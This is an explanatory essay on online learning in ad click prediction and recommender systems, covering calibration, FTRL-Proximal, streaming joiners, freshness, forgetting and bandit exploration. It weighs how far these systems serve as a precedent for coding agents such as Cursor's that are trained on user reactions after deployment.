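# Online learning in recommender and advertising systems as a precedent for AI agents that learn from deployment

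## Click prediction, ranking and learning from deployment

Online learning means continually updating a machine-learning model as data arrives, instead of training it once on a fixed dataset. Search companies have used it for more than a decade to predict which advertisements people will click. Some recommender systems, the software that picks the videos, products or posts a person sees, work similarly. Each time the system shows an ad or item, it gets a little evidence for updating the model, which then picks what the next person sees. Since 2025, Cursor, which makes a code editor, has trained AI coding assistants in a comparable loop, using the reactions of the programmers who use them. How much the experience with older systems applies to these assistants depends on how each part of the loop works.

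### One search ad through the loop

*Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt and colleagues, 2013) described how Google chose which search ads to show. When someone searches for "yarn for sale", the system matches the query against keywords that advertisers have chosen to find candidate ads. For each candidate, a model estimates P(click | q, a), the probability of a click if the system shows ad a for query q. (Over many showings, this becomes the click-through rate, or CTR, which is the share of an item's showings that users click.) An auction then uses the estimates and the advertisers' bids to determine whether any ads appear, in what order, and what each advertiser pays for a click. Once the page loads, the person may click an ad.

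Whether or not the person clicks on the ad, the system gets a training example made up of features and a label. The features, such as the words of the query and the text of the ad, are written as a very long list of numbers, nearly all zero. The label y is 1 for a click and 0 for no click. Google's model in 2013 was a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum s to a number between 0 and 1 with the function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). If the model predicted 0.15 and the person clicked, training shifts the weights of the features present so that a similar ad gets a slightly higher estimate next time. Without a click, it shifts them the other way. Google copies the trained model to many data centres, where it scores new queries many billions of times a day. Google doesn't have to pay people to label the examples, because users supply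 the labels by clicking or not clicking.

### Why the prediction has to be a true probability

The yarn query comes from *On the Factory Floor* (Anil, Gadanho and colleagues, 2022), a later account of Google's search-ads model. One yarn shop has an estimated CTR of 15.3% and another 10.4%. We can add hypothetical bids of $1.00 per click from the first shop and $1.40 from the second. Advertisers pay only for clicks, so showing an ad once is worth the bid times the click probability.

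| | Bid per click | Predicted CTR | Expected value of one showing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First shop | $1.00 | 15.3% | 15.30 cents |
| Second shop | $1.40 | 10.4% | 14.56 cents |

The first shop wins even though its bid is lower. If the auction charges the winner just enough to keep its place, the shop pays 14.56/0.153, or about 95 cents, per click.

If the model overestimates only the second shop's click rate, predicting 11.5%, showing that shop's ad appears to be worth 16.1 cents. The ad wins the slot, although its true value is still 14.56 cents. The mistake costs 0.74 cents per showing, or $7.40 per thousand showings. The price is also wrong, because the second shop pays about $1.33 per click in an auction it should have lost.

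A model is calibrated when its probabilities match actual click rates, so that users click on 15.3% of the showings it rates at 15.3%. An ad system needs calibration as well as the right order because it can also leave a slot empty. Suppose the model overstates both shops' click probabilities by a tenth. The order stays the same, and so does the price under this pricing rule. But if an empty slot is worth 16 cents, perhaps because poor ads drive users away, both ads are worth less than that and neither should appear. The inflated values, 16.8 and 16.02 cents, would lead the system to show an ad anyway.

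Standard training does not guarantee this kind of calibration. Anil and colleagues explain that it brings the average error over a whole dataset to about zero, while individual predictions can remain biased. Overestimates for yarn may cancel out underestimates for car insurance, but both auctions still get inaccurate predictions. A prediction of 15.3% can also go out of date, unlike a correct translation, because shops run out of stock and rivals rewrite their ads. Google's model therefore trains in a single pass over the logged examples in time order, and continues training as new ones arrive.

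### Recommenders, and a short history

Given some context, such as the last video a person watched, a recommender picks items from a large collection, much as an ad system picks ads. There are no bids, and a simple recommender always shows something. It therefore mainly needs to put the best items first, and doubling every score would not change the page because the order would stay the same.

Some recommenders learn online, but the typical one learns more slowly than the ad systems. *Reinforcement Learning for Recommendations and Search*, an overview of the field, describes the usual practice as periodic retraining on historical data, with the immediate click or purchase as the target. Mallika Rao, an engineering manager who has worked at Netflix and Twitter, says in QCon's *Adaptive Recommenders in the Real World* that clicks and viewing time often take days or weeks to influence the model.

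Learned click models go back to the 2000s. In 2007 Matthew Richardson, Ewa Dominowska and Robert Ragno of Microsoft published a logistic regression that estimated click rates for ads too new to have a history. In 2013 McMahan and colleagues called the problem well studied. Their model had billions of coefficients in a single layer, which the FTRL-Proximal algorithm updated from the stream of clicks. By 2022 Google had replaced it with a deep neural network that was trained on more than a hundred billion examples and handled well over 100,000 requests a second. The network still read its data once, in order, and the process of learning from clicks had hardly changed.

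*CORAL* (2026) describes a newer arrangement in which a language model does an engineer's work of tuning a live recommender. The model monitors the recommender's operating signals, changes its settings, measures the effect and consults a memory of earlier changes before making the next one. In A/B experiments, which give randomly chosen groups of users different versions, the system improved both engagement and serving efficiency on two large social platforms. The language model's weights stay fixed throughout, so it learns only from its record of past attempts.

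### Policies, rewards and agents

The terms used to describe Cursor's assistants come from reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and reward. Cursor Tab, the simpler of the two, predicts a programmer's next edit and may display it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. Its model is a policy, which is a rule that assigns a probability to each available action in a given situation. Here, the situation is the state of the code, and the actions are showing any one of the possible suggestions or showing nothing.

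The reward is the number that training tries to increase. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, 0 for silence. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

which is positive only when p exceeds 25%. The policy that earns the most reward therefore speaks up above that threshold and keeps quiet below it. Google's click model hands a probability to a separate auction, which makes the decision. Tab makes the decision itself and never has to state p.

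Data is on-policy when the current version of the model produced it. After an update changes the weights, any acceptances collected before it are off-policy because users were responding to an earlier version. Cursor's basic update formula is valid only for on-policy data, so the company keeps deploying new checkpoints (saved versions of the weights) to collect fresh reactions.

Acceptance is also a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the outcome someone wants, which here is useful code. Clicks are a proxy too. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) points out that people click for convenience and skip things because the timing is wrong. Neither action therefore reliably reveals a preference.

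Tab makes one move at a time, while an agent is an AI system that carries out a task through many steps. A coding agent asked to repair a failing test may open four files, run the test, rewrite a function, run the test again and report back. The full record of those steps is called a trajectory.

Learning from deployment means improving an AI agent with data from its real use, here mainly by changing its weights. The developer collects trajectories and what users said or did next, turns those reactions into rewards, and adjusts the weights so that the kinds of steps users responded well to become more probable. An agent that saves notes for its next session also learns, but its weights don't change.

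Developers can already train agents in simulation, but *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues), an account of Cursor's coding agent, argues for learning from real use because users are much harder to simulate than computers. A copy of a file system and a terminal can be very faithful, whereas an artificial user introduces errors that the agent then trains on. Benchmarks also miss much of what users do in *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding-agent sessions. They tend to reward a single finished patch, but the most common request in the sessions is for help understanding existing code, and most sessions run over several turns of correction. *SWE-chat* also proposes training better artificial users on such records. Real use might then improve simulation instead of replacing it, though the argument for live feedback holds for as long as artificial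 users are poor.

### The claim that recommenders are a precedent

Rao is due to make the comparison explicitly on 17 November 2026 at QCon San Francisco, a conference for senior software engineers. In her abstract in the programme of QCon (2026), she lists problems that teams building agents now report, including uncertain evaluation, feedback loops, drifting behaviour and the choice between exploring and exploiting, and says these "are not new". She says recommender teams have spent years running systems that adapt in production, and that their lessons "apply directly" to agents. Her subject is the machinery around the model, such as evaluation and monitoring, and for that machinery her claim is plausible. It is doubtful that the lessons apply "directly", because two systems can share a problem and still need different remedies if the remedy in one depended on mistakes doing little harm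 and on a large volume of clicks.

A more formal case comes from Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, who put recommenders, ride-sharing platforms and coding assistants into one class. They call it measurable deployment: the system is too limited to find the best possible policy, but a reward signal keeps arriving after release. In that setting, they argue, learning should never stop. The system's own actions alter its surroundings, conditions drift for outside reasons, the goals themselves shift, and situations turn up that no training run contained. (They exempt cases like checkers, where a program has already solved the game.)

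Their best evidence besides Tab comes from Lyft, which in 2021 began matching drivers to riders with a policy that updates itself from live results. Lyft credits the system with more than $30 million in extra revenue a year. Its engineers also said that trusting a self-updating algorithm is hard, and they ran extensive experiments before the global rollout. Tab and Lyft's system both make short decisions with a countable result, such as an accepted suggestion or a completed ride, so they are better evidence for continual learning in general than for continual learning in agents on long tasks.

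Not everyone sees recommender and advertising systems as a precedent for agents that learn from deployment. The documentation of RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) calls Tab the first successful case of improving a production service with online RL. Lyft's system is older, and so are the click models, although those learn to predict clicks and are not RL in the strict sense. Global Neighbours' *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* raises a different objection in a passage on Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models. It says that recommendation algorithms simply reinforce existing tastes, while AI systems in everyday life face goals that are far more ambiguous and harder to measure.

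### Four differences

The most visible difference is the length of the task. A click is feedback on one decision, the choice to show that ad. Agents work for minutes on a task. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports mean times per benchmark task of 6.7 minutes for Cursor's agent with its Composer 2.5 model and 17.7 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest reasoning setting. A single piece of feedback may have to cover every step taken in that time. If the user is unhappy, the cause could be the last edit or a file that the agent never opened. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to come back to the user only every few hours or less often.

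Ad systems and Tab also have many more outcomes to learn from than agents do. Every ad shown produces a label, either "click" or "no click", and Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the signals of success for coding agents working with people as "noisy, delayed, and sparse". To address this, the paper trains a critic, a second model that scores trajectories, on 24 features of the agent's visible behaviour plus human feedback where any exists. Cost also limits the number of outcomes. Composer 2.5 cost $0.44 per task in the comparison above, and at that price, as many tasks as Google's hundred billion training examples would cost $44 billion. Agent developers therefore have to learn more from each outcome. This may be possible, since the Cursor team expects a verdict on a finished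 task to be clearer than one on a single edit.

An agent's mistakes can be more harmful and harder to undo than an ad system's. In the yarn auction, a wrong choice wastes 0.74 cents and the next search starts afresh, but an agent that runs the wrong command can delete someone's data. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a deployed agent gets only one try at each real situation, because nobody can easily reset the world. This matters most for exploration, which means choosing an action partly to learn its value even though another looks better now. A search engine can show a doubtful ad a thousand times for a few dollars, but few users would let an agent try a doubtful change to their customer database even once. The problem is milder for code, because version control lets a programmer undo most edits.

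Finally, the two settings differ in what the outcome measures. In pay-per-click advertising, the advertiser pays for the click itself, whether or not the searcher was satisfied. An agent's finished work produces no equivalent event. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of rewards for coding agents, infers the user's verdict from their next message. "No, revert it" is a rejection, a new requirement implies approval, and the same request in new words suggests that the agent misunderstood. A language model labels the messages and also records whether the user's judgement was fair, since users can be wrong. Cursor tracks whether an agent's edits persist in the codebase, but an edit can also persist because nobody has looked at it yet.

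## Updating a model from a live stream of clicks

### One update, worked through

Google's 2013 logistic regression learned from one showing of an ad at a time. Write w for its weights, x for the showing's features (in the simplest case, 1 for each one present and 0 for each one absent), p for the predicted click probability and y for the label. The log loss measures how wrong the prediction was:

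ℓ = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p).

If someone clicks an ad that the model rated at 50%, the loss is 0.7. If the model rated it at 1%, the loss is 4.6. The gradient of this loss, which gives the direction in which it rises fastest, is simply (p − y)x. Every present feature therefore gets a push equal to the prediction error, and absent features get none. The update subtracts the gradient, scaled by a learning rate η:

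w ← w − η(p − y)x.

Here is one update for a yarn ad with three features and a learning rate of 0.1 (the numbers are invented).

| | Before | After a click | After no click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of a constant that is always present | −2.000 | −1.915 | −2.015 |
| Weight of "yarn" in the query | 0.200 | 0.285 | 0.185 |
| Weight of "free delivery" in the ad | 0.100 | 0.185 | 0.085 |
| Predicted CTR for this ad | 15.4% | 19.1% | 14.9% |

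When the model predicts a 15.4% chance of a click, a click moves each weight about 5.5 times as far as a non-click does. If 15.4% is the true rate, non-clicks are also about 5.5 times as common, so the updates cancel out on average. If the true rate is 20%, the updates from clicks outweigh those from non-clicks and the prediction rises. The model can thus learn a probability from a stream of yes-or-no outcomes. Each update also takes little computation, because a typical example has only hundreds of non-zero features out of billions.

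### FTRL-Proximal and a learning rate for each weight

Google wanted as many weights as possible to be exactly zero in the copies that served users, since zeros need no storage. Plain gradient descent almost never produces an exact zero. McMahan and colleagues used FTRL-Proximal ("follow the proximally regularized leader"), which picks new weights after each example by solving

w_next = argmin over w of [ G·w + ½ Σ c_s‖w − w_s‖² + λ₁‖w‖₁ ].

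G is the sum of all gradients so far, so the first term favours weights that would have reduced past losses. The second term keeps the new weights close to the earlier ones, w_s, with strengths c_s set by the learning rate. The third term penalises the absolute size of every weight. Without the third term, the method gives exactly the same weights as online gradient descent.

The algorithm stores one running number, z, for each weight. The weight is zero while |z| ≤ λ₁, and −η(z − sgn(z)λ₁) otherwise. Suppose λ₁ is 1 and a new word appears in three unclicked ads that the model rated at 15%. Each ad adds 0.15 to z, bringing it to 0.45, so the weight stays at zero. If two more ads with the same rating are clicked, each adds −0.85, which brings z to −1.25 and gives the word a small positive weight of 0.25η. A feature takes up no space on the servers until it has built up some evidence, which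 matters because in some of Google's models half of all distinct features occurred only once in billions of examples. A cruder rule, which ignores a feature until it has appeared a set number of times, needed more than three times as many non-zero weights for the same accuracy.

The learning rate brought a larger improvement. The standard schedule lowers one shared rate over time, for instance to 1/√t after t examples. McMahan and colleagues explain the flaw with ten coins. Someone flips one coin per round, and the model has one weight per coin for its chance of heads. Say that after 10,000 flips the first coin has had 9,900 and the tenth only four. The shared rate is 0.01 for both, although the model knows almost nothing about the tenth coin. If each coin follows its own count, the first still gets about 0.01 but the tenth gets 1/√4 = 0.5, and learns fifty times as fast. Google's formula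 for weight i uses squared gradients instead of counts,

η_i = α / (β + √(Σ g_i²)),

where α and β are tuned constants.

Google judged the change by AUC, the probability that the model scores a random clicked showing above a random unclicked one. AucLoss is 1 − AUC, roughly the share of such pairs in the wrong order. Separate learning rates cut AucLoss by 11.2%, in a setting where the team considered 1% a large cut. The neural network that later replaced this model uses AdaGrad, an optimizer that also gives each weight its own rate. (The same running totals provide a rough measure of how uncertain a prediction is, which helps with exploration.)

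### Testing on the next example

A model that trains continuously is hard to test, because a fixed test set goes out of date and any examples held back for testing can't be used for training. Google uses progressive validation, which scores the model's prediction on each example just before training on it. Computing the gradient already requires that prediction, so testing adds almost no computation. Every example is used for both testing and training, and the scores measure the model on data newer than anything it has trained on.

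Google totals these scores by the hour and breaks them down by country, query topic and page layout, since an overall improvement can hide worse predictions in one of these groups. It compares models only on the same examples. Even a perfect model has an average log loss of 0.69 on ads with a 50% click rate and 0.10 on ads with a 2% rate, so a change in the mix of ads can look like a change in the model's accuracy.

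For agents, progressive validation would suit a critic that predicts whether a user will keep the agent's work, because the critic makes its prediction before the user decides. It is less suited to evaluating the agent itself. A new checkpoint would have taken different steps on yesterday's task, so the user's decision about that work doesn't measure the new checkpoint's performance.

### From the page to the servers

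A system that learns from clicks has to infer non-clicks, because they leave no record. *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (Xinran He, Junfeng Pan and colleagues, 2014) described an "online joiner" that matches clicks to ad showings by a shared request ID. If no click arrives within a waiting window, the joiner labels the showing as a non-click and sends it to training. Facebook's model used decision trees to turn the raw features into new ones, and a logistic regression to make predictions from those. The trees were slow to train, so the team proposed retraining them every day or two and updating only the logistic regression in near real time.

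If the click stream feeding the joiner stalls while the record of showings keeps flowing, every ad appears to go unclicked. The model learns that click rates are close to zero, the auction values ads at almost nothing, and the system may show fewer of them. In the yarn example above, just a hundred false non-clicks would lower the prediction from 15.4% to about 3%. The Facebook team suggested disconnecting the trainer automatically when the data changes abruptly. An agent that learns from user reactions needs the same protection, at least where its developer treats silence as feedback.

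*Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a ByteDance recommendation system that receives user actions and features in separate queues, neither of which is guaranteed to arrive in order. A joiner pairs each action with the features from the same request. It looks for the features first in memory and then in a store on disk, which can keep them for a purchase that comes days later.

Most examples are non-clicks and teach the model little, so these companies throw many of them away. This raises the click rate in the training data. If 20 of 1,000 showings get clicks, the true rate is 2%. Keeping all the clicks but only a tenth of the 980 non-clicks leaves 20 clicks in 118 examples, or 17%. Google corrects for this during training by giving each kept non-click more weight, which in this example means counting it ten times. Anil and colleagues warn against keeping too small a fraction,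 because very large weights can make training unstable. ByteDance instead corrects the prediction by shifting its log odds when the model serves users. In this example the shift is log 0.1, or −2.3, which turns 17% back into 2%.

The new weights must then reach the machines that serve users. Monolith's models usually take up several terabytes, nearly all of it sparse parameters. Each of these weights is tied to one user, item or word, and the model uses it only when that ID appears. Sparse parameters are stored in embedding tables, which hold a short list of numbers for each ID. The rest are dense parameters, the neural network weights used in every prediction.

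Monolith keeps a list of the IDs whose embeddings have changed and sends only those embeddings to the servers, about once a minute. If 100,000 IDs change and each embedding has 1,024 numbers, the update is about 400 megabytes. It sends the dense weights once a day, when traffic is lowest. The servers therefore combine fresh embeddings with a network that may be a day old, but Liu and colleagues saw no conspicuous loss from the mismatch. They explain that dense weights change much more slowly because every example affects them, whereas a single batch updates only a few embeddings.

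### How much freshness is worth

Facebook trained models on one day's data and tested them on the days that followed. Going from weekly to daily training lowered normalized entropy by about 1%. (Normalized entropy is the model's log loss divided by the loss from always predicting the average click rate.)

Liu and colleagues tested shorter intervals in a simulation. They took seven days of public ad data from Criteo, an advertising company, trained a model on the first five days, and split the other two into 10, 50 or 100 pieces. The model scored each piece before training on it, while a batch model stayed fixed.

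| Time between updates | AUC with online training | AUC of the batch model | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66% | 79.42% | 0.24 |
| 1 hour | 79.78% | 79.44% | 0.34 |
| 30 minutes | 79.80% | 79.43% | 0.37 |

Updating every 30 minutes cut AucLoss by 1.8%, which would count as large by Google's 2013 standard, though the data are different. Updating every five hours achieved about two thirds of that cut. Going from one hour to 30 minutes put only two more pairs in the right order out of every 10,000. This simulation gives little reason to go from half an hour to one minute, although Liu and colleagues conclude that the interval should be as short as possible.

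Their live test appears to show a much larger gain. Over seven days on one of ByteDance's ad models, online training beat batch training by 14.0% to 18.1% each day, or about 16% on average. Liu and colleagues report these figures as "AUC improvement", not as gains in clicks or revenue, and do not say what the percentages are relative to. If 16% is a share of the whole AUC, an online model with an AUC of 80% would imply a batch model at 69%. If it is a share of the AUC above 50%, the level of random guessing, the batch model would be at about 76%. Either gap is many times larger than the simulated one. The size of the gap would depend heavily on the age of the batch model, which they do not report. The test is good evidence that freshness helped in production, but not of how much it helped.

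### Old data against new

A model that updates quickly risks learning too much from an unusual day. Iyer, Acharya and colleagues (2018) studied this problem at Microsoft's Bing Ads in *A Unified Batch Online Learning Framework for Click Prediction*. People search differently on Labor Day, for example, and a model that fits that day closely will do worse on the next. The researchers tried two ways to limit this overfitting.

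One is early stopping. Each day the model starts from yesterday's weights and makes only k passes over the new data, with learning rate α. The other adds a proximal penalty, so that training minimizes

F(w) + (λ/2)‖w − w_yesterday‖²,

where F is the loss on the new data. A large λ ties the model to its past, and a small one lets it chase the latest batch. The two methods come to nearly the same thing when αkλ = 1. With a roughly constant gradient, k steps move the weights by αk times the gradient, and the penalized solution moves them by 1/λ times the gradient. In Microsoft's tests 5 or 10 passes worked best at a rate of 0.00001. With 50 or more the model overfitted to the new day, and with 2 or 3 it learned too little.

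Iyer and colleagues also compared a model updated daily with one retrained from scratch each day on the previous week's data. The updated model did better on several days and avoided two sharp drops in performance that the retrained model showed when the data shifted. A model that had stopped updating more than two months before the test kept most of its advantage over the original model. It also beat a model trained from scratch on a single week of data about a month before the test. For this system, training on a longer history mattered more than training recently. The company still compared each day's accuracy, click rate and data volume with earlier days before accepting an automatic update, and it kept old snapshots of the model so that it could revert to them.

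### How production systems update now

Systems that companies described in 2025 and 2026 update at different speeds. The streaming service Tubi retrains its ranking model daily on recent viewing, according to *TubiFM* (2026). Google first trains its ad models on months or years of past data, which takes a couple of days, typically on 64 to 256 of its TPU chips. After that, one to four chips are enough because new data arrives only as fast as people create it, according to *Scalable Machine Learning Training Infrastructure for Online Ads Recommendation* (Kurian, Sardashti and colleagues, 2025). The system saves a checkpoint after each training cycle, which may last an hour. If a machine fails mid-cycle, the system returns to the last checkpoint and repeats that cycle's data, so that each event counts exactly once.

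Several companies update parts of the same system at different speeds. *Gryphon-v2* (Lipkina, Ulianova and colleagues, 2026) explains that Yandex Music's recommender gets online updates from recent listening, while a larger "teacher" model, which supplies training targets and never serves users, refreshes once a day. *TAGR* (2026) describes a model for live-stream ads at the Chinese video company Kuaishou that trains continually on requests and reactions as they arrive. One part, which adjusts the model towards a learned reward, updates only intermittently for stability.

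Kuaishou's newer recommenders are the most relevant to language models, because they generate an item's identifier piece by piece, much as a chatbot generates text. In *RecoGEM*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say that software for serving language models often keeps the weights fixed for as long as a server runs, but that recommenders need new weights while the server is running. They recorded up to 107 weight updates a minute across a production cluster, counting one each time a live server took on new weights, so the figure is not the number of new model versions. In the busiest hour, each server received 346 gigabytes of new weights.

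Monolith's daily schedule for dense weights was therefore a choice that suited one system. A generative model can load new weights while it serves users, but that doesn't show whether frequent training is good for a language model.

### Dense weights and forgetting

When Monolith updates the embedding of one video, the embeddings of all the others don't change. A language model also has an embedding table, for words and word fragments, but most of its skill lies in dense weights that it uses for every request. Training it to work better with one company's database changes the same weights it uses to explain a legal clause or write a test. New training can therefore make the model lose older abilities, which is known as catastrophic forgetting.

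Recommenders also train dense weights on live data, and they seem to do so without serious forgetting, probably because they do one job and each day's traffic covers nearly all of it. An agent's traffic covers less of what it can do. If a million programmers use it for web development, its training stream will rarely include Fortran or chemistry, so training on that stream won't restore those skills if they degrade.

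Microsoft's experiments hint at a danger for language models. Iyer and colleagues started online learning from four different models, each a week apart, and after about a month all four performed about equally well. This is good for a click model, because it hardly matters where training begins. But a language model's starting point contains almost everything it knows, and online learning could erase it. The proximal penalty only partly prevents this, because it ties each version to the one before, and many small steps can still take the model far from the original. Iyer and colleagues also mention a version of the penalty called elastic weight consolidation, which came from research on forgetting in neural networks. It penalizes changes to each weight separately, with larger penalties for weights that mattered more for earlier data.

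Language models can lose much of their existing knowledge when they learn new facts. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Jessy Lin, Luke Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) taught a small model new facts and then tested it on an older set of general-knowledge questions. Updating all the weights cut its score by 89%. Training a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights added while the original ones stay fixed, cut it by 71%. Their method cut it by only 11%, and the model learned the new facts equally well. The method uses a model with a large table of memory slots and changes only the slots that the new facts activate unusually strongly. This resembles Monolith's list of changed IDs, and it suggests that sparse updating could work for language models if developers built them with a sparsely used component like this table.

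Training by reward may also erode a model's older abilities less than training on fixed answers. In *RL's Razor*, Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal (2025) compared the two at equal performance on a new task and found that reinforcement learning (RL) preserved older abilities much better. Forgetting depended on how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from the original model's. On-policy training tends to keep them close because it makes some of the model's own answers more likely. This is encouraging for agents that learn from deployment, since RL on their own trajectories is the obvious way to train them. But the experiments didn't test hundreds of updates in a row, over which distance from the original model can build up.

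### Memory files and adapters

A click model can register that a shop has run out of yarn only after people stop clicking, and it can store that fact only in its weights. A coding agent can inspect the project directly and record what it finds in a memory file. When a team switches to a new test command, for example, the agent can write down the command and read it at the start of the next task. The note works immediately and doesn't affect the agent's other abilities, and a programmer can correct or delete it. For facts that change quickly and apply to one project, a memory file therefore seems better than a weight update.

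But notes take up space in the agent's input, a wrong note misleads the agent until somebody removes it, and some skills are hard to write down. For example, an agent probably needs practice on many trajectories to learn when a failing test points to a bug elsewhere. Skills like that, which don't go out of date in an hour, should be trained into the weights.

Adapters fall in between. A company might train one on thousands of accepted edits to capture a house style too diffuse to write down as a list of rules. The 71% drop shows that an adapter can do serious harm while it is switched on. But the original weights don't change, so the developer can switch the adapter on for that company's code and leave it off for everything else.

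Recommender engineers have started using adapters too, mainly to save bandwidth. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates*, calculate that sending a tenth of a 200-terabyte embedding table over a standard data-centre link takes more than 26 minutes, while at ByteDance more than a tenth of the embeddings changed within ten minutes. Their system trains small adapters on the serving machines, and was 0.04% to 0.24% more accurate than one that sends selected changes across the network.

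A system can also keep its slower model away from live traffic. *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) describes a recommender that reasons about what a user may want and prepares suggestions in advance, while a faster model responds in real time and a ranking model combines the two. The reasoning model is trained incrementally as new items arrive, with an explicit requirement to keep its existing capabilities.

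If an agent can get fresh facts from notes and the project's own files, stale knowledge is a weak reason to retrain it every few hours. Cursor retrains its coding agent in cycles of about five hours, but the benefit there is that a short cycle keeps the training data close to on-policy.

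## Showing uncertain options in order to learn about them

A click model learns only about the ads the system shows, however often it updates. Suppose an old ad has 30 clicks in 1,000 showings and a new ad has none in 20. A system that always picks the ad with the highest observed click rate will show the old one every time. But an ad with a true click rate of 5% has a 36% chance of getting no clicks in 20 showings. If that is the new ad's true rate, the system never collects the data needed to correct its estimate, and it loses about two clicks per hundred showings for as long as it runs.

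### Regret

Regret measures this kind of loss. It is the expected reward of the best choices minus the expected reward of the choices the system made:

R(T) = E[Σ r(t, a*_t)] − E[Σ r(t, a_t)].

The sums run over T showings, a_t is the ad the system showed at time t, and a*_t is the ad with the highest expected reward. If each click counts as a reward of 1, showing the old ad a million times gives a regret of 20,000.

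*A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) treats the choice of a news article as a contextual bandit problem. At each visit, the algorithm uses information about the user and the available articles to pick one article, then records whether the user clicks. It gets no data on how the user would have responded to a different article. To keep its total regret low (the expected clicks lost compared with always showing the best article), it sometimes has to try an article that looks worse.

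The simplest method, epsilon-greedy, picks at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the option with the best record. With two ads and an ε of 10%, the new ad gets at least 50,000 of the next million showings, which is enough to reveal its true click rate. After that, the old ad still gets 5% of showings, which loses about 1,000 clicks per million. Lowering ε over time reduces this loss, but epsilon-greedy still gives as many random showings to an ad with a long, poor record as to one with almost no record.

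Upper confidence bound (UCB) methods favour options with little data by adding a bonus to each estimate that shrinks as evidence builds up. They then pick the option with the highest total. In the version that Li and colleagues tested, the bonus is α/√n, where n is the number of times the option has been shown and α is a tuned constant. With α at 0.2, the old ad scores 3.0% + 0.6% = 3.6% and the new one scores 0% + 4.5% = 4.5%, so the system shows the new ad. If nobody clicks, the new ad's score falls below the old ad's after 11 more showings, but an ad with a true rate of 5% has a 43% chance of getting a click in those 11 showings. Versions with a mathematical guarantee also let the bonus grow slowly with the total number of showings, so the system never abandons an ad for good. Their regret grows only with the logarithm of T, which is the best possible rate.

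LinUCB, the algorithm that Li and colleagues introduced, does the same for each kind of user. It describes the user with a list of features x and scores each article as

θ·x + α√(xᵀA⁻¹x).

The first term is the click rate predicted from weights θ, which the algorithm fits to past clicks. The matrix A records which kinds of users have seen the article. It starts as the identity matrix, and each showing adds xxᵀ to it. Suppose there are only two features, one for younger readers and one for older ones, and LinUCB has shown the article to 399 younger readers and 3 older ones. The diagonal entries of A are then 400 and 4, so the bonus is α/20 for a younger reader and α/2 for an older one. LinUCB will therefore keep trying the article on older readers even after it has learned how younger ones respond.

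### A Thompson choice between two ads

Thompson sampling uses randomness to explore. For each ad, the system keeps a probability distribution over possible click rates, based on the evidence so far. It draws one rate from each distribution and shows the ad with the highest draw. Draws for an ad that has been shown many times vary little, while draws for a new ad vary widely and are sometimes high enough for the system to show it.

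For clicks, the usual choice is a Beta distribution. An ad with S clicks and F non-clicks gets Beta(S + a, F + b), whose average is (S + a)/(S + a + F + b). The numbers a and b are the prior, which represents what the system assumes before it shows the ad. They have the same effect as adding a clicks and b non-clicks to the ad's counts.

Suppose the new ad has received one click in its 20 showings, while the old ad still has 30 in 1,000. The table gives the average of each distribution, with its standard deviation in brackets.

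| Prior | Old ad | New ad | Chance of showing the new ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1): every click rate is equally likely | 3.1% (0.5) | 9.1% (6.0) | 86% |
| Beta(3, 97): most ads are near 3% | 3.0% (0.5) | 3.3% (1.6) | 53% |

With the second prior, the system might draw 2.9% for the old ad and 4.1% for the new one in a given round. It then shows the new ad and updates that ad's distribution. A click raises the average to 4.1%, while a non-click lowers it only slightly.

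Both rows have the same click record, but the change in prior reduces a strong preference for the new ad to nearly even odds. The seemingly neutral Beta(1, 1) prior assumes an average click rate of 50%, and an ad needs about 30 unclicked showings to bring that down to 3%. With 10,000 new ads, that is about 300,000 showings. A prior based on how earlier ads performed avoids most of this waste. A bad prior does damage mostly early on, though, because evidence eventually outweighs it. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling*, Chapelle and Li simulated ten options with click rates of 8% to 10% using the Beta(1, 1) prior, and Thompson sampling still had lower regret than UCB.

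### What exploration earned at Yahoo

Li and colleagues tested LinUCB on the main news panel of Yahoo's front page. In May 2009 Yahoo showed randomly chosen articles to a random sample of visitors, which produced about 36 million records in a week. The researchers then replayed this log. At each recorded visit the algorithm picked an article. If its pick matched the article Yahoo had shown, the visit counted and the algorithm learned from the result. Otherwise they skipped the visit. Since Yahoo's choices were random, the visits that counted were a fair sample of what the algorithm would have met live. (Propensity weighting extends this idea to logs in which some choices were likelier than others.)

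LinUCB got 12.5% more clicks than an epsilon-greedy method that ignored differences between users. This gain combines the benefits of personalization and smarter exploration, which the other results from the same test, in the table, help to separate. The table shows click rates among visitors who got the article that looked best at the time, as multiples of the rate for random articles.

| | All the data | 1% of the data |
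|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy, same for everyone | 1.596 | 1.234 |
| UCB, same for everyone | 1.594 | 1.354 |
| Epsilon-greedy, personalized | 1.739 | 1.342 |
| LinUCB, personalized | 1.730 | 1.482 |

(The personalized rows use models that share some weights between articles. The 12.5% came from a version without shared weights.)

With plenty of data, nearly all of the gain comes from personalization, and random exploration (epsilon-greedy) does as well as UCB. With 1% of the data, UCB methods do about 10% better than epsilon-greedy, with or without personalization. Choosing carefully what to explore therefore helps when data is scarce, as it is for agents.

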